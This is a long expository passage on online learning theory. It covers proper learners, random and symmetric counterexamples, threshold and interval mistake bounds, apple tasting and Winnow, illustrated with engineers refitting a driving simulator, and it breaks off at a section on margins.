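Without randomness, a proper learner can be wrong in every round on an infinite class of singletons. It can do much better if it draws its model at random and the next input does not depend on the draw. Chase and Mehalel proved that such a learner can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds to at most order d log T, where d is the Littlestone dimension. The best earlier bound was of order d log⁶ T. For some classes no proper learner can beat d log T by more than a constant factor, although for others a proper learner needs only d mistakes.

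Singletons show where the logarithm comes from. Suppose T is 10,000 and there are T / ln T roads, or about 1,086. In every round the adversary asks about a closed road. If the learner names one of the 1,086 roads uniformly at random, it errs with probability 1/1,086 each time, which adds up to about 9.2 expected mistakes. If it names only roads that it has not yet seen to be closed, the adversary goes through them one by one, and the expected number of mistakes is 1/1,086 + 1/1,085 + … + 1/2, or about 6.6. Mixing the two policies does not help, because the adversary knows the learner's probabilities. It asks about the likeliest road in whichever group they favour, the roads already known to be closed or the remaining ones.

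To prove the upper bound, Chase and Mehalel start from the standard optimal algorithm and try to imitate it with random draws from the version space. They consider two cases.

1. Some distribution over the candidates differs from the algorithm's prediction with probability at most 2/T on every input. The learner draws from it. Rounds in which the algorithm is right cost at most 2 mistakes in total, and the algorithm is wrong at most d times.
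2. No such distribution exists. Then there are at most T³ inputs such that every candidate differs from the algorithm on at least one of them. The learner sorts the candidates into groups by that input. Each group has a smaller dimension than the whole, because it contains only candidates on the side that the algorithm predicted against.

The learner doesn't know which group contains the truth, so it sets up experts that each assume a different group, and it tests every group again in the same way. The dimension falls at each split, so T^(3d) experts are enough. An exponential-weights method like the one for N candidates then makes on the order of log(T^(3d)) mistakes, plus the d + 2 made by the best expert, for a total on the order of d log T.

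With n singletons, the algorithm predicts "closed" everywhere, and a uniformly drawn singleton differs from that prediction with probability 1/n on each road. If n is at least T/2, this draw is close enough, and the learner makes at most about three mistakes. If n is smaller, each road becomes a group with one candidate in it, and the learner makes on the order of log n mistakes while weighing the n experts against each other.

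As with the regret bounds, the guarantee fails if the planner searches the simulator after the draw. If the engineers name a random untried road each time, the planner sends the car there. The open road is equally likely to come anywhere in the random order, so randomising only halves the worst case, to an average of 499.5 futile trips.

### Random counterexamples

A less hostile source of counterexamples can also help the learner. If the learner proposes road 5 and road 8 is open, the model is wrong about exactly those two roads. A source that picks one of them at random, with equal probability, reveals the open road half the time. On average, the learner then makes two wrong proposals before the right one, whether there are 1,000 roads or a million.

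Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, studied sources that draw the counterexample from a known probability distribution, restricted to the inputs on which the proposal is wrong. For any finite class of N candidates, they found a proper learner that needs at most log₂ N queries in expectation. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) also studied this game, and Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, replaced log₂ N with 2d. The 2d bound is larger for the million simulators with six surfaces, where d is 18 (36 queries against about 20), but far smaller for a million singletons.

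Braverman and colleagues have a short proof that a single well-chosen proposal makes progress at least half the time. When the version space has dimension k, the learner scores each candidate *h* by the probability that the candidates agreeing with *h* on a random test input still have dimension k. It then proposes the candidate with the highest score.

The proposal and the truth earn the same score on inputs where they agree, so the proposal's lead must come from inputs where they disagree. On each of those inputs, at most one of the two answers can keep the dimension at k, by the mistake-tree argument behind the standard optimal algorithm. The true answer therefore keeps it at k with probability at most one half. The counterexample comes from these inputs and reveals the true answer, so the dimension falls with probability at least one half. Each fall takes at most two queries on average,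 and the learner needs one more to propose the last remaining candidate, so the average total is at most 2d + 1.

For the mountain roads, the road the tests are least likely to check gets the highest score. If that road isn't the open one, the counterexample is more likely to be the open road than the road the learner named.

### Symmetric counterexamples

Braverman and colleagues extended the result to every *symmetric* source. A source is symmetric if, after the same history of proposals, swapping the proposal and the truth does not change the counterexample it gives (or its distribution over counterexamples). Random counterexamples meet this condition. So does a fixed test suite that runs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, because the first input on which two functions differ does not depend on which of them is the model. With such a suite, one counterexample is enough if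 the learner names the road that the suite checks last, because the suite reaches any other open road first.

The general proof treats each round as a game. The environment picks a truth, the learner picks a proposal, and the environment wins if the counterexample leaves the dimension unchanged. For any two candidates, the same mistake-tree argument shows that the environment's chances of winning with one as the truth and the other as the proposal, and with these roles exchanged, add up to at most 1. If the learner knew the distribution from which the environment picks the truth, it could draw its proposal from the same distribution and keep the environment's chance of winning to at most one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game there is a single distribution over proposals that achieves the same bound against every truth, so the learner does not need to know the environment's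 distribution.

This again gives at most 2d + 1 expected queries, but for a learner that randomises. Braverman and colleagues also built a symmetric source that forces at least d/2 expected queries. It takes a complete mistake tree, follows the paths of the proposal and the truth, and returns the input where they split. When the truth is a random path, the paths split at the top half the time and one level lower a quarter of the time, so each query moves the learner down at most two levels on average.

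The learner must know how the source picks its counterexamples, because that rule is part of the game the learner solves. It is still an open question whether a deterministic learner can match the bound for every symmetric source.

### Endless lists of roads

The proof needs a finite class, and the singletons show that this requirement matters. Braverman and colleagues number infinitely many roads 1, 2, 3 and so on. The source draws from the roads on which the model is wrong, choosing road n with probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the learner names road 20 and the open road is number 30. The model is wrong on both roads, but road 20 is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn, so the learner almost certainly finds out only that road 20 is closed.

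The learner can name a much higher number, but there is no last road. If the open road is far enough beyond every number the learner would name in its first 50 rounds, the learner will almost certainly get 50 useless replies. The same holds if the learner randomises, since the open road can lie far out in the tail of its choices. The dimension is still 1, and an improper learner still needs only one counterexample. The minimax step fails because the game is now a contest to name the larger number, which whoever moves second wins.

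Chase and colleagues give a version in which the candidates are the intervals between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n and the test points are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They recover a bound by also drawing the truth at random, from a known distribution over a countable class. Their learner starts with a finite set of candidates that contains the truth with probability at least three quarters, and runs the finite method on that set for a limited number of queries. Each time this fails, it moves to a larger set that leaves out half as much probability. With dimension d, the chance that m queries fail on a set containing the truth is at most m^d/2^m, which doesn't depend on the size of the set. The expected total number of queries is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, but this is an average over truths, and a rare one may take far longer.

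When no uniform bound limits the length of the loop, Braverman and colleagues suggest measuring progress by counting the queries needed before the first failure in a fixed sequence of tests lies beyond position m. If the tests are random, a first failure at about the m-th test means that the model is wrong on roughly one input in m. Engineers can therefore measure how rare the failures have become, even though the repairs may never stop.

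### Is a planner symmetric?

A planner is not a symmetric source, because it finds only the errors that make a plan look better than it is. On the mountain roads, if the model names road 5 and road 8 is open, the planner returns road 5, and if the model names road 8 and road 5 is open, it returns road 8. It always returns the road the model named, which is the worst case and forces 999 repairs.

The same bias is harmless when the exception is a danger. Suppose that 999 roads are safe, one has a hidden landslide, and each candidate simulator marks one road as unsafe. If the simulator marks road 5 but the landslide is on road 8, it is again wrong about both roads. The planner avoids road 5, so it can only crash on road 8, and that crash reveals where the landslide is. The proper learner therefore needs at most one counterexample. This planner isn't symmetric either, since it would crash on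 road 5 if the two roads were swapped, but here its bias helps the learner.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on whether each exploit rules out more than the model that produced it. A false opportunity, such as a shortcut that exists only in the simulator, may be specific to one candidate, and the next candidate may contain a different one. A missed danger is an error that many candidates share, so one crash rules them all out. Model classes in which each candidate has its own promising plan are therefore the greater concern for engineers who refit a simulator.

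They could make the source symmetric by sending the car to randomly chosen roads and reporting the first wrong prediction. The learner would then need two counterexamples on average, but only two roads in 1,000 would expose an error, so each counterexample would take about 500 drives. Nearly all of these drives would be wasted confirming that a road the model calls closed is closed. Counting only counterexamples leaves out these drives, and finding a reward in one unknown place among many remains slow whatever model the learner proposes.

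### When the correct answer is missing

A driver may report that the simulator was wrong without saying what the car did instead. With two possible outputs, the report still reveals the correct one, since an output that isn't 1 must be 0. With more outputs, each report rules out only one of them. Braverman and colleagues call this *bandit feedback* and show that, for a finite class with k outputs and a symmetric source, a proper learner needs at most on the order of d·k·log k queries in expectation.

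An arithmetic example shows why the number of outputs matters. Each input is three digits from 0 to 6. Each candidate multiplies the digits by three fixed coefficients, also from 0 to 6 and not all zero, adds the results and outputs the remainder after division by 7. There are 342 candidates and the dimension is 3. If each random counterexample comes with the correct remainder, about one candidate in seven remains each time, so the version space shrinks to about 49, then 7, then 1. If the learner is told only that its own remainder was wrong, each counterexample eliminates only about one candidate in seven, and it takes about 38 of them to get down to one candidate. Braverman and colleagues use classes of this type to show that the factor k·log k is sometimes unavoidable.

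The learner keeps one expert for each possible list of answers to the counterexamples so far. Each expert predicts with the standard optimal algorithm as if its list were correct. When a new counterexample arrives, the learner lowers the weight of the experts that agreed with the refuted output and raises the weight of the others, with a larger relative increase for experts with little weight. In each round, with good probability, the expert with the true answers either loses a dimension or gains weight. It can lose a dimension only d times, and between these losses its weight can rise only about k times, up to logarithmic factors.

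The upper bound holds for every finite class, but the matching lower bound is known only for particular classes. The practical advice for engineers is to log both that the prediction was wrong and what the car did.

### When the learner can only refit

The learners described so far know the whole class, but a team with only a consistent oracle, such as a calibration program, does not. Such an oracle can exist even when no program can run the standard optimal algorithm. If the candidates can be listed, a program can check them in order until it finds one that fits the data, and it must eventually stop because the true one fits.

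On the mountain roads, releasing whatever the program returns can take 999 repairs. Taking a majority vote over the returned simulators works much better. If three simulators each predict that a different single road is open, at most one of them predicts "open" for any given road, so the majority vote is "closed" for every road. The team has reconstructed the improper model without knowing that the class consists of singletons.

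The learner of Kozachinskiy and Steifer applies this idea to any class of finite dimension. It first relies on the latest simulator alone and asks for a new one after each mistake. After 16 mistakes, the 16 newest simulators vote. When the vote is wrong on an input, the learner keeps eight of the simulators that gave the wrong answer and discards the other eight. Every simulator returned later must give the right answer on that input, so it disagrees there with the eight that were kept. This disagreement is a branching point of a mistake tree. Once there are 16 such groups, their 128 simulators vote together, and the process repeats at larger scales.

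Each new scale raises the guaranteed Littlestone dimension of the collected simulators by one half. The simulators all come from the class, so their dimension can't exceed d, and the process must stop before it reaches a scale that would require more. For d = 1 this allows at most 271 mistakes, however many roads there are. That is many more than the single mistake of a learner who knows the class, but for a million roads it is far below 999,999.

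Calibration runs also take time. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) therefore scores a learner on both its mistakes and its calls to an oracle that returns a best-fitting candidate. According to *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026), Attias and colleagues showed that when some candidate is right, learners built on such an oracle can be simulated with a much weaker one that indicates only whether any candidate fits the data.

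The vote is improper, so it brings back the problem of the cyclic ranking. An older method by Assos and colleagues also votes over returned models, with weights, and makes at most C^d mistakes for some unspecified constant C. A randomised version of that method proposes only members of the class and has a bound on its expected number of mistakes. Kozachinskiy and Steifer leave open whether their simpler vote can be converted in the same way.

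## A safe limit on a continuous scale

The classes so far have been lists of candidates or classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Many physical quantities that the engineers model lead to classes of neither kind. A car holds a certain bend up to some speed and slides at every higher speed, and that limit may be any real number between 0 and 128 km/h. Each candidate model has a single limit and outputs 1 for speeds up to it and 0 for speeds above it. Learning theorists call such functions *thresholds*.

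If the test speeds come at random, thresholds are about as easy to learn as an infinite class can be. Their VC dimension is 1, because the car may hold or slide at any one speed, but no limit lets it slide at 40 km/h and hold at 60. If the engineers always set the model's limit to the fastest speed at which the car has held, the model is wrong only when a safe drive beats that record, and it never calls an unsafe speed safe. If the speeds are independent draws from one distribution, the n-th safe drive sets a record with probability at most 1/n. Over 10,000 drives, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

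An adversary who chooses the speeds can make any deterministic learner wrong on all 10,000 drives. The adversary first asks about 64 km/h. If the learner predicts that the car holds, the adversary answers that it slid, which puts the limit below 64, and next asks about 32. If the learner predicts a slide, the adversary answers that the car held, and asks about 48. Each question halves the remaining range, and both halves contain possible limits, so the adversary can contradict the learner every time. The class therefore has complete mistake trees of every depth, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite.

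Fixing the true limit in advance doesn't help the learner. The adversary can work out the learner's predictions beforehand and shrink the range as before. After each slide it also discards a thin strip just below the speed asked about, so that the range still includes its upper end. At least one real number lies in all of these ranges, and if that number is the limit, the learner is wrong on every question. Working down a list succeeds when the limit is a fraction, but not when it can be any real number, because no list contains them all.

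After 20 questions the remaining range is only about 12 centimetres per hour wide, but the mistake bound counts an error that small the same as an error of 30 km/h. To get a useful bound, the engineers have to decide how large an error must be to count as a mistake.

### Rounding the scale

The simplest option is to let the car drive only at whole numbers of km/h, from 1 to 127. The true limit can still be any real number, but limits of 63.2 and 63.9 give the same output at every permitted speed, so they count as one candidate. There are 128 candidates, from a car that slides at every permitted speed to one that holds at all of them.

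The version space is always an unbroken run of possible limits, and each question cuts it into two shorter runs. If the learner predicts in favour of the longer run, a mistake leaves the shorter one. Each mistake therefore at least halves the run, and seven mistakes are enough to reduce 128 possible limits to one. The adversary can force all seven by always asking about the middle. Maass and Turan proved that binary search is optimal for this class. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives the count as ⌊log₂ c⌋ for c possible limits. If the engineers want steps of one metre per hour, they have 128,000 possible limits and a bound of 16, so a scale a thousand times finer adds only nine mistakes.

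Proper learners are at no disadvantage here. The majority vote over a run of limits is the middle limit, so a team that can release only models from the class can still follow the vote. But the choice among the limits that fit matters. Maass and Turan point out that a learner who always proposes the lowest one may need a counterexample for every step of the scale, which is 127 here. In each counterexample, the car holds at a speed that the model called unsafe.

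Rounding the limit works only if the planner's speeds are rounded too. Suppose the simulator stores limits in whole km/h, the planner may choose any speed, and the true limit is 63.4. The car holds at 63.3 and slides at 63.6. The first result rules out every whole-number limit up to 63, and the second rules out every limit from 64 up. The version space is empty after two drives, so the guarantee of at most seven mistakes no longer holds.

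Engineers who need the continuous scale can instead count a mistake only if the speed was more than half a km/h from the true limit. The learner keeps its limit in the middle of the remaining range, so every mistake at least halves the range. After a mistake that counts, the range still extends at least from the true limit to the misjudged speed, so it is more than half a km/h long. After k such mistakes, the range is also at most 128/2ᵏ km/h long, so k is at most seven, the same bound as before. Learning theorists call a gap like this around the boundary a *margin*, and it also gives bounds when the boundary runs through many dimensions.

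### A band with two ends

Some quantities have both a lower and an upper safe limit. On a steeply banked, icy bend, a slow car slides down the slope and a fast one slides up it. The safe speeds form a band whose two ends are unknown, and the band may be empty. With 127 whole-number speeds, each end has about 128 possible positions, so two binary searches would take 7 + 7 = 14 mistakes.

Daga and Ramu found the exact answer in 2026, and it is 12. Until then only the order of growth was known. On a scale of m speeds, an adversary can force d mistakes exactly when m + 1 is at least P(d), where for d ≥ 3

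- P(d) = 7 · 2^(d/2 − 2) if d is even,
- P(d) = 5 · 2^((d − 3)/2) if d is odd.

For m = 127, the relevant values are P(12) = 112 and P(13) = 160. Since 128 lies between them, the adversary can force 12 mistakes and no more.

Fourteen is too many because the two searches share one scale. If the car holds at 64 km/h, the lower end is one of the 64 speeds up to 64, and the upper end is one of the 64 speeds from 64 to 127, so each search makes at most six mistakes. A natural learner predicts a slide at every speed until the car first holds, which is its first mistake, and then runs both searches. It therefore makes at most 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 mistakes.

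To avoid the last mistake on this scale, the learner has to change one prediction and predict that the car holds at 64, even though it has not yet held at any speed. If the prediction is right, the learner has made no mistakes so far and makes at most 12 in the two searches. If it is wrong, that is the first mistake, and the whole band lies below 64 or above it. The second mistake comes when the car holds at a speed where the learner predicted it would not. The two searches inside the smaller stretch then add at most 5 + 5 mistakes, for a total of at most 12. If the car instead first holds at some other speed, before any question about 64, that is one mistake. One end of the band then has fewer than 64 possible positions, so the searches add at most 5 + 6 mistakes, and the total is again at most 12.

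The adversary can force those 12 mistakes by asking about 64, then 32 and 96, then 16, 48, 80 and 112, and so on. Each time the learner predicts that the car will hold, the adversary answers that it slid. The first time the learner predicts a slide, the adversary answers that the car held, then plays both binary searches to the end. A learner that first predicts a slide at 32 makes one mistake at 64, one at 32 and ten in the searches. A learner that first predicts a slide at 16 makes three mistakes at 64, 32 and 96, one at 16 and eight in the searches. No other choice brings the total below 12.

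Daga and Ramu show that the natural learner makes one more mistake than the optimum on about half of all scales with fewer than 100,000 speeds, and never more than one extra. They also built an optimal learner that works for every scale. On random streams it made more mistakes on average than the natural learner, so a team that expects ordinary traffic rather than inputs chosen by an opponent may as well keep the natural one.

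Counting candidates gives the right answer for 127 speeds, because there are 8,129 possible bands and halving makes at most 12 mistakes on them. With 100 speeds there are 5,051 bands and the halving bound is still 12, but the optimum is 11. For larger scales, doubling m + 1 adds exactly two mistakes, one for each end of the band. If the safe speeds may form two separate bands, perhaps because the suspension shakes the car off the road at some speed in between, the formula gives 21 mistakes for 127 speeds.

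### Limits on the whole numbers

The whole numbers are an intermediate case between a rounded scale and a continuous one, because they have gaps but no upper end. Suppose a new tyre's limit is a whole number of laps, possibly zero, and nobody knows how large it could be. An input is a number of laps, and the output is 1 if the tyre lasts that long. No single mistake bound holds for every possible limit, because an adversary using only limits below 2ⁿ can force n mistakes, for any n.

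Still, the learner can ensure that it makes only finitely many mistakes. It predicts that the tyre will last, however many laps the question names, until a tyre fails. If the first failure comes in a question about 1,000 laps, the limit is one of the 1,000 numbers from 0 to 999, and binary search makes at most nine more mistakes. The engineers can't say how many mistakes to expect until that first failure.

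That learner's mistake count depends on the distance at which a tyre first fails, and a planner may well begin by asking about a million laps. The learner could then make up to 20 mistakes on a tyre that lasts three laps. A more cautious learner predicts that a tyre will last up to 2s + 1 laps and fail beyond that, where s is the longest distance a tyre has lasted so far. Each time a tyre lasts longer than predicted, s more than doubles. If a tyre fails beyond 2s + 1 laps, as predicted, the learner changes nothing. Once a tyre fails at a distance the learner predicted it would last, the learner starts a binary search between s and that distance, where at most s + 1 possible limits remain. This learner makes at most 18 mistakes if the true limit is 1,000 laps and at most four if it is three laps, whatever distances the planner asks about.

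To measure such cases, Bousquet and colleagues extend the Littlestone dimension from whole numbers to ordinals, which continue counting after all the whole numbers. The tyre has dimension ω, the first ordinal after the whole numbers, because the learner can name a bound after its first mistake. A road that is endless in both directions and changes from gravel to tarmac at some unknown kilometre post has dimension ω + 1. The learner's first mistake shows only that the change lies on one side of some post, which may leave infinitely many possible positions, so the learner may have to wait for a second mistake before it can name a bound. With the right predictions, every mistake lowers the ordinal, and since no sequence of ordinals can decrease for ever, the mistakes must stop.

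Their criterion is whether the class has an infinite mistake tree, which is a stronger condition than having finite trees of every depth. For the tyre, whatever number x is at the top of a tree, the branch on which the tyre fails leaves only x possible limits, so the tree below that branch must end. Trees can have any finite depth, but the choice of top question limits how deep a tree can go. For the bend, the adversary's questions form a single tree that never ends, with 64 at the top, 32 and 96 below it, then 16, 48, 80 and 112. After any finite number of answers, the remaining gap still contains infinitely many possible limits.

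The proof uses a game in which one player names inputs and the other answers 0 or 1. The answering player wins as soon as no candidate fits all the answers. Since any such win comes after finitely many moves, a theorem of Gale and Stewart guarantees that one of the players has a winning strategy. If it is the player who names inputs, that strategy is an infinite mistake tree. Otherwise, the learner always predicts the opposite of what the answering player's winning strategy would answer next. When the prediction is wrong, the true answer matches the strategy's, and only then does the learner advance the game by one move. If the mistakes never stopped, the strategy would eventually leave no candidate that fits the answers, which is impossible because the true candidate always fits them.

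The same criterion determines how quickly a learner can improve on random tests from a fixed source. Bousquet and colleagues prove that if the class has no infinite mistake tree, a learner's average error can fall exponentially with the number of tests. The tyre problem meets this condition. For thresholds on the real numbers, every learner has some source on which its error falls no faster than about 1/n after n tests. Trusting the fastest safe drive already achieves 1/n, so the engineers can't do much better with random tests on the bend.

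### Driving at the model's limit

A planner that minimizes travel time always drives at the model's limit. The loop corrects only limits that are too high, because driving at a limit that is too low never causes a slide.

A successful drive still proves that the true limit is at least the speed driven. How much this helps the engineers depends on their rule for repairs. Suppose the true limit is 50.3 km/h, the engineers know only that it lies between 0 and 128, and the car will make 10,000 trips. We can compare rules by how few slides they allow and how little speed they lose, where lost speed is the gap between the true limit and the speed driven, added up over all trips without a slide.

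Some teams would use a *halve and never raise* rule, which starts the limit at 64 km/h and halves it after every slide. The car slides at 64 and holds at 32, so the limit stays at 32 and every later trip is 18.3 km/h slower than it could safely be. In general, this rule can permanently lose up to half of the true limit.

If the engineers *bisect to a tolerance*, they set the limit to the middle of the remaining range, use successes as well as slides to narrow the range, and stop when it is 1 km/h wide. The car slides at 64, holds at 32 and 48, slides at 56 and 52, holds at 50 and slides at 51, so the engineers settle on 50.

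They could also *bisect for ever*, always setting the limit to the middle of the remaining range. The lost speed shrinks towards zero, but the car slides on 5,001 of the 10,000 trips.

| Repair rule | Slides | Lost speed per trip at the end | Lost speed over 10,000 trips | Most slides for any limit of at least 1 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve and never raise | 1 | 18.3 km/h | about 183,000 km/h | 6 |
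| Bisect to 1 km/h | 4 | 0.3 km/h | about 3,020 km/h | 6 |
| Bisect for ever | 5,001 | almost 0 | about 21 km/h | no maximum |

The slides match the binary digits of the true limit, written as a fraction of 128. Each 0 is a trip on which the middle of the range was too fast and the car slid, and each 1 is a trip on which the car held. The team that halves its speed and never raises it slides once for each 0 before the first 1. The team that stops when the range is 1 km/h wide slides once for each 0 in the first seven digits, and the team that never stops slides once for every 0. If the limit is exactly 50 km/h, the car of the team that never stops holds at 50 on the sixth trip and slides on every trip after that, at 51, 50.5, 50.25 and so on.

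Endless bisection also wrongly assumes that a road's safe limit never changes. After 30 trips the range is about a tenth of a millimetre per hour wide, and at that scale a gust of wind or a warmer tyre determines whether the car holds. Eventually the car will slide at a speed lower than one at which it once held, and no threshold fits both results. The tolerance should therefore be no finer than the amount the limit varies from day to day.

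Above that floor, the right tolerance depends on the number of trips. Halving the tolerance causes at most one more slide and saves at most half the old tolerance on each trip. Suppose the engineers consider a slide as bad as 1,000 km/h of lost speed, added up over all trips. Over 10,000 trips, going from a quarter to an eighth of a km/h saves up to 1,250 km/h, which is worth another slide. Going on to a sixteenth saves at most 625 km/h, which is too little. If the car makes only 100 trips, even going from 16 km/h to 8 saves at most 800 km/h, so it isn't worth a slide either.

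Bisection is also a poor choice if the engineers want to avoid crashes. The lower bound of seven mistakes for 128 limits counts both slides and safe speeds that the model refused. Only the slides are exploits, and the engineers can keep those down by approaching the limit from below. If they start at 1 km/h and raise the limit by 1 km/h after each success, the car slides exactly once, at 51. The slow trips on the way up lose 1,240 km/h, which brings the lost speed over 10,000 trips to about 4,200 km/h.

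If a second slide is allowed, they can climb much faster. They try 16, then 31, 45, 58 and so on, making each step 1 km/h smaller than the last. After the first slide they go back to the last safe speed and climb by 1 km/h at a time. Here the car holds at 16, 31 and 45, slides at 58, holds from 46 to 50 and slides at 51. The lost speed totals about 3,070 km/h, hardly more than with bisection, and the car slides twice instead of four times. The puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall has the same solution. For 128 possible limits, the team needs up to 127 test drives if one slide is permitted, 16 if two are, nine if three are and seven if seven are, so bisection makes sense only when test drives are very scarce.

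### Feedback only on accepted trips

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner that doesn't choose its inputs and gets feedback only on the ones it accepts. On the bend, this corresponds to a timetable that sets a speed for each trip, with the model approving or refusing that speed.

They found a way to convert learners for the ordinary game into learners for this one. Raman and colleagues restate it. Suppose that with full feedback a learner makes at most M₊ wrong approvals and M₋ wrong refusals. Then some randomised learner with feedback only on approved trips makes at most

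M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes in expectation over T trips. The formula comes from occasional experiments. Let the learner approve a trip that it would refuse with some small probability p. The experiments cause at most pT slides on average. A wrong refusal may repeat about 1/p times before an experiment exposes it, so the wrong refusals cost at most M₋/p. The sum of the two is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), and it is then 2√(T·M₋).

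On the scale of 127 speeds, the engineers can choose how to divide the mistakes between slides and wrong refusals. If they approve every speed that isn't yet proven unsafe, they never refuse a safe trip, but a timetable that works down from 127 km/h can make the car slide 127 times. If they accept one wrong refusal, they can limit the slides to 14. They begin by refusing only the 15 highest speeds, 113 to 127. If they learn that the car would have held at 113, they approve every speed still in doubt, and the car can slide at most 14 times. Until a refusal proves wrong, they refuse one speed fewer at the top of the remaining range after each slide.

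Over 1,000 trips with feedback only on approvals, the converted version of this second policy makes at most 14 + 2√1,000 mistakes on average, or about 77, compared with at most 127 for approving everything in doubt. Over 10,000 trips its bound rises to 214, so approving everything in doubt has the better bound. Raman and colleagues show that every finite class has a bound that does not grow with the number of trips, which for this scale is 127. Without such a bound, the engineers would have to keep experimenting for as long as the car drives. Those experiments need not be random. According to *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, a deterministic learner can keep its mistakes over T trips to the order of √(L·T·log T) on any class of Littlestone dimension L, and for some classes no deterministic learner does better.

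A planner that drives at the model's limit is easier to handle than a timetable because the engineers choose the speed of the next trip by setting the limit. This is the self-directed game of Devale and colleagues. For a single limit, the learner goes through the speeds from slowest to fastest, approves each until the car slides, and refuses the rest. It makes one mistake however many speeds there are, even on the continuous scale, where the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

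The icy banked bend, which has both a lowest and a highest safe speed, is much harder. If the engineers know one safe speed, they can increase the speed from that point until the car slides, then return to it and decrease the speed until the car slides again, making two mistakes. If they know none, the safe band may be a single speed or empty, and the search is as slow as the search for a single passable mountain road. With 100 speeds and 100 trips planned at each, they again risk about 100 mistakes. In the game with full feedback, an adversary could force only 11 mistakes on the same scale.

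The lost speed on the simple bend stays hidden because nobody using the model drives faster than it allows. Reports from drivers who don't use the model can expose it. In *Online Set Learning from Precision and Recall Feedback* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2026), a learner proposes a set of items, then either finds out whether a random item from its own set belongs to the true set or sees a random item from the true set. On the bend, the true set contains the safe speeds, and its random items could be the logged speeds of other drivers who took the bend without sliding.

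If some candidate is right, the logs alone are enough. Cohen and colleagues study a learner that proposes the smallest set in the class containing every item revealed so far. They prove that its total loss over T rounds is at most of order d·log² T, where d is the VC dimension. For a speed limit d is 1, so the learner succeeds even though an adversary could force unlimited mistakes on this class. It always proposes the fastest logged speed, which can't exceed the true limit, so the planner finds no exploit. Choosing just any limit that fits the logs doesn't work, because a limit of 128 km/h fits every log of a safe drive.

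If the logged speeds are spread evenly over the safe range, the fastest of n logs is below the true limit by an average of 1/(n + 1) of that limit. On this bend, that is about half a km/h after 100 logs. But if the other drivers never take the bend faster than 40 km/h, the model's limit stays at 40 and the planner keeps driving 10 km/h slower than it safely could.

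## Weighted rules over many features

The safe limit on a bend depends on one number, but most failures depend on many things, and the engineers often don't know which of them matter. Suppose they record 1,024 yes-or-no conditions for every drive, such as rain, cobbles, a trailer, a worn tyre or a low sun. Five of these conditions are dangerous, and a drive fails whenever at least one of the five is present. The other 1,019 are harmless, and nobody knows which are which. Here, an output of 1 means the drive fails.

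There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five conditions from 1,024, so halving makes at most 43 mistakes, but a single vote takes 9.3 trillion evaluations. With 20 dangerous conditions, the list would have more than 10⁴¹ entries.

Another learner needs much less memory, storing only 1,024 marks. It treats every condition as dangerous until a safe drive shows that it is harmless, so it never misses a failure. But an adversary can make it wrongly predict a failure 1,019 times by presenting drives with one harmless condition each.

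### Winnow

Littlestone found a learner that needs almost as little computation and whose mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of conditions. He called it *Winnow* because it separates the relevant conditions from the irrelevant ones. It keeps a weight for each condition, starting at 1.

1. Add up the weights of the conditions present on the drive.
2. Predict a failure if the total is more than 512, which is half the number of conditions. Otherwise predict a safe drive.
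3. If the prediction was right, change nothing.
4. If the drive failed although the prediction was "safe", double the weight of every condition that was present.
5. If the drive was safe although the prediction was "failure", set the weight of every condition that was present to 0.

Suppose black ice is one of the five, and 40 conditions are present on the first icy drive. The total is 40, so Winnow predicts a safe drive. The car slides, and all 40 weights go up to 2. After ten missed failures on icy roads, ice has a weight of 1,024, which is enough to predict a failure by itself. Harmless conditions that happen to accompany the ice also gain weight, but they lose all of it when they cause a false alarm.

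The proof counts the doublings and the zeroings separately. A doubling follows a failure, so at least one dangerous condition was present and its weight doubled. A zeroing follows a safe drive, when no dangerous condition was present, so the weight of a dangerous condition never decreases. No weight can exceed 1,024, because a weight doubles only when the total, which includes it, is at most 512. The weight of each of the five dangerous conditions can therefore double at most ten times, so there are at most 50 doublings.

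All the weights together add up to 1,024 at the start. Each doubling adds at most 512 to this sum and each zeroing removes at least 512. The sum can't fall below 0, so there are at most two more zeroings than doublings, or 52. Winnow therefore makes at most 102 mistakes. For k dangerous conditions out of n, the same argument gives

2k log₂ n + 2.

Winnow doesn't require a value for k. If the engineers know that at most five conditions are dangerous, they can lower the threshold to about 102, which reduces Littlestone's bound to 86. He also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than k⌊log₂(n/k)⌋ mistakes, which is 35 here, so Winnow's guarantee is within a factor of three of the best possible. Each prediction takes at most 1,024 additions instead of 9.3 trillion evaluations.

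Because the bound is logarithmic, the engineers can add many features without raising it much. Suppose a drive may also fail because of a pair of conditions, such as ice together with a trailer. Littlestone suggests treating every combination as a separate condition. There are 523,776 pairs, which with the single conditions makes 524,800 features. If five of these are dangerous, Winnow makes at most 192 mistakes, which is less than double the earlier bound, though the list of features is 512 times as long.

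When a planner uses the model, only the mistakes that cause doublings are exploits. The proof that there are at most 50 doublings doesn't depend on the zeroings, so it holds even if the planner reports no false alarms. But without those reports, harmless conditions keep any weight they have gained, and the model may go on refusing safe routes. To remove that weight, the engineers have to send the car on some of the refused routes.

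### Real-valued features and the margin

Speed, load and tyre temperature are numbers, so the engineers can combine them in a *linear rule*, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. If this score is positive, the rule predicts that the car holds, and if it is negative, that the car slides. A constant feature, always equal to 1, lets the rule include an offset. The safe limit on a bend is a linear rule that uses only speed and this constant, so an adversary can force mistakes forever, and adding more features doesn't prevent this.

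As in the bend example, a margin around the true boundary makes the number of mistakes finite. If the true coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the absolute value of an input's score is its distance from the boundary. Every input is at least a distance γ, the margin, from the boundary. R is the greatest length of any input, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features.

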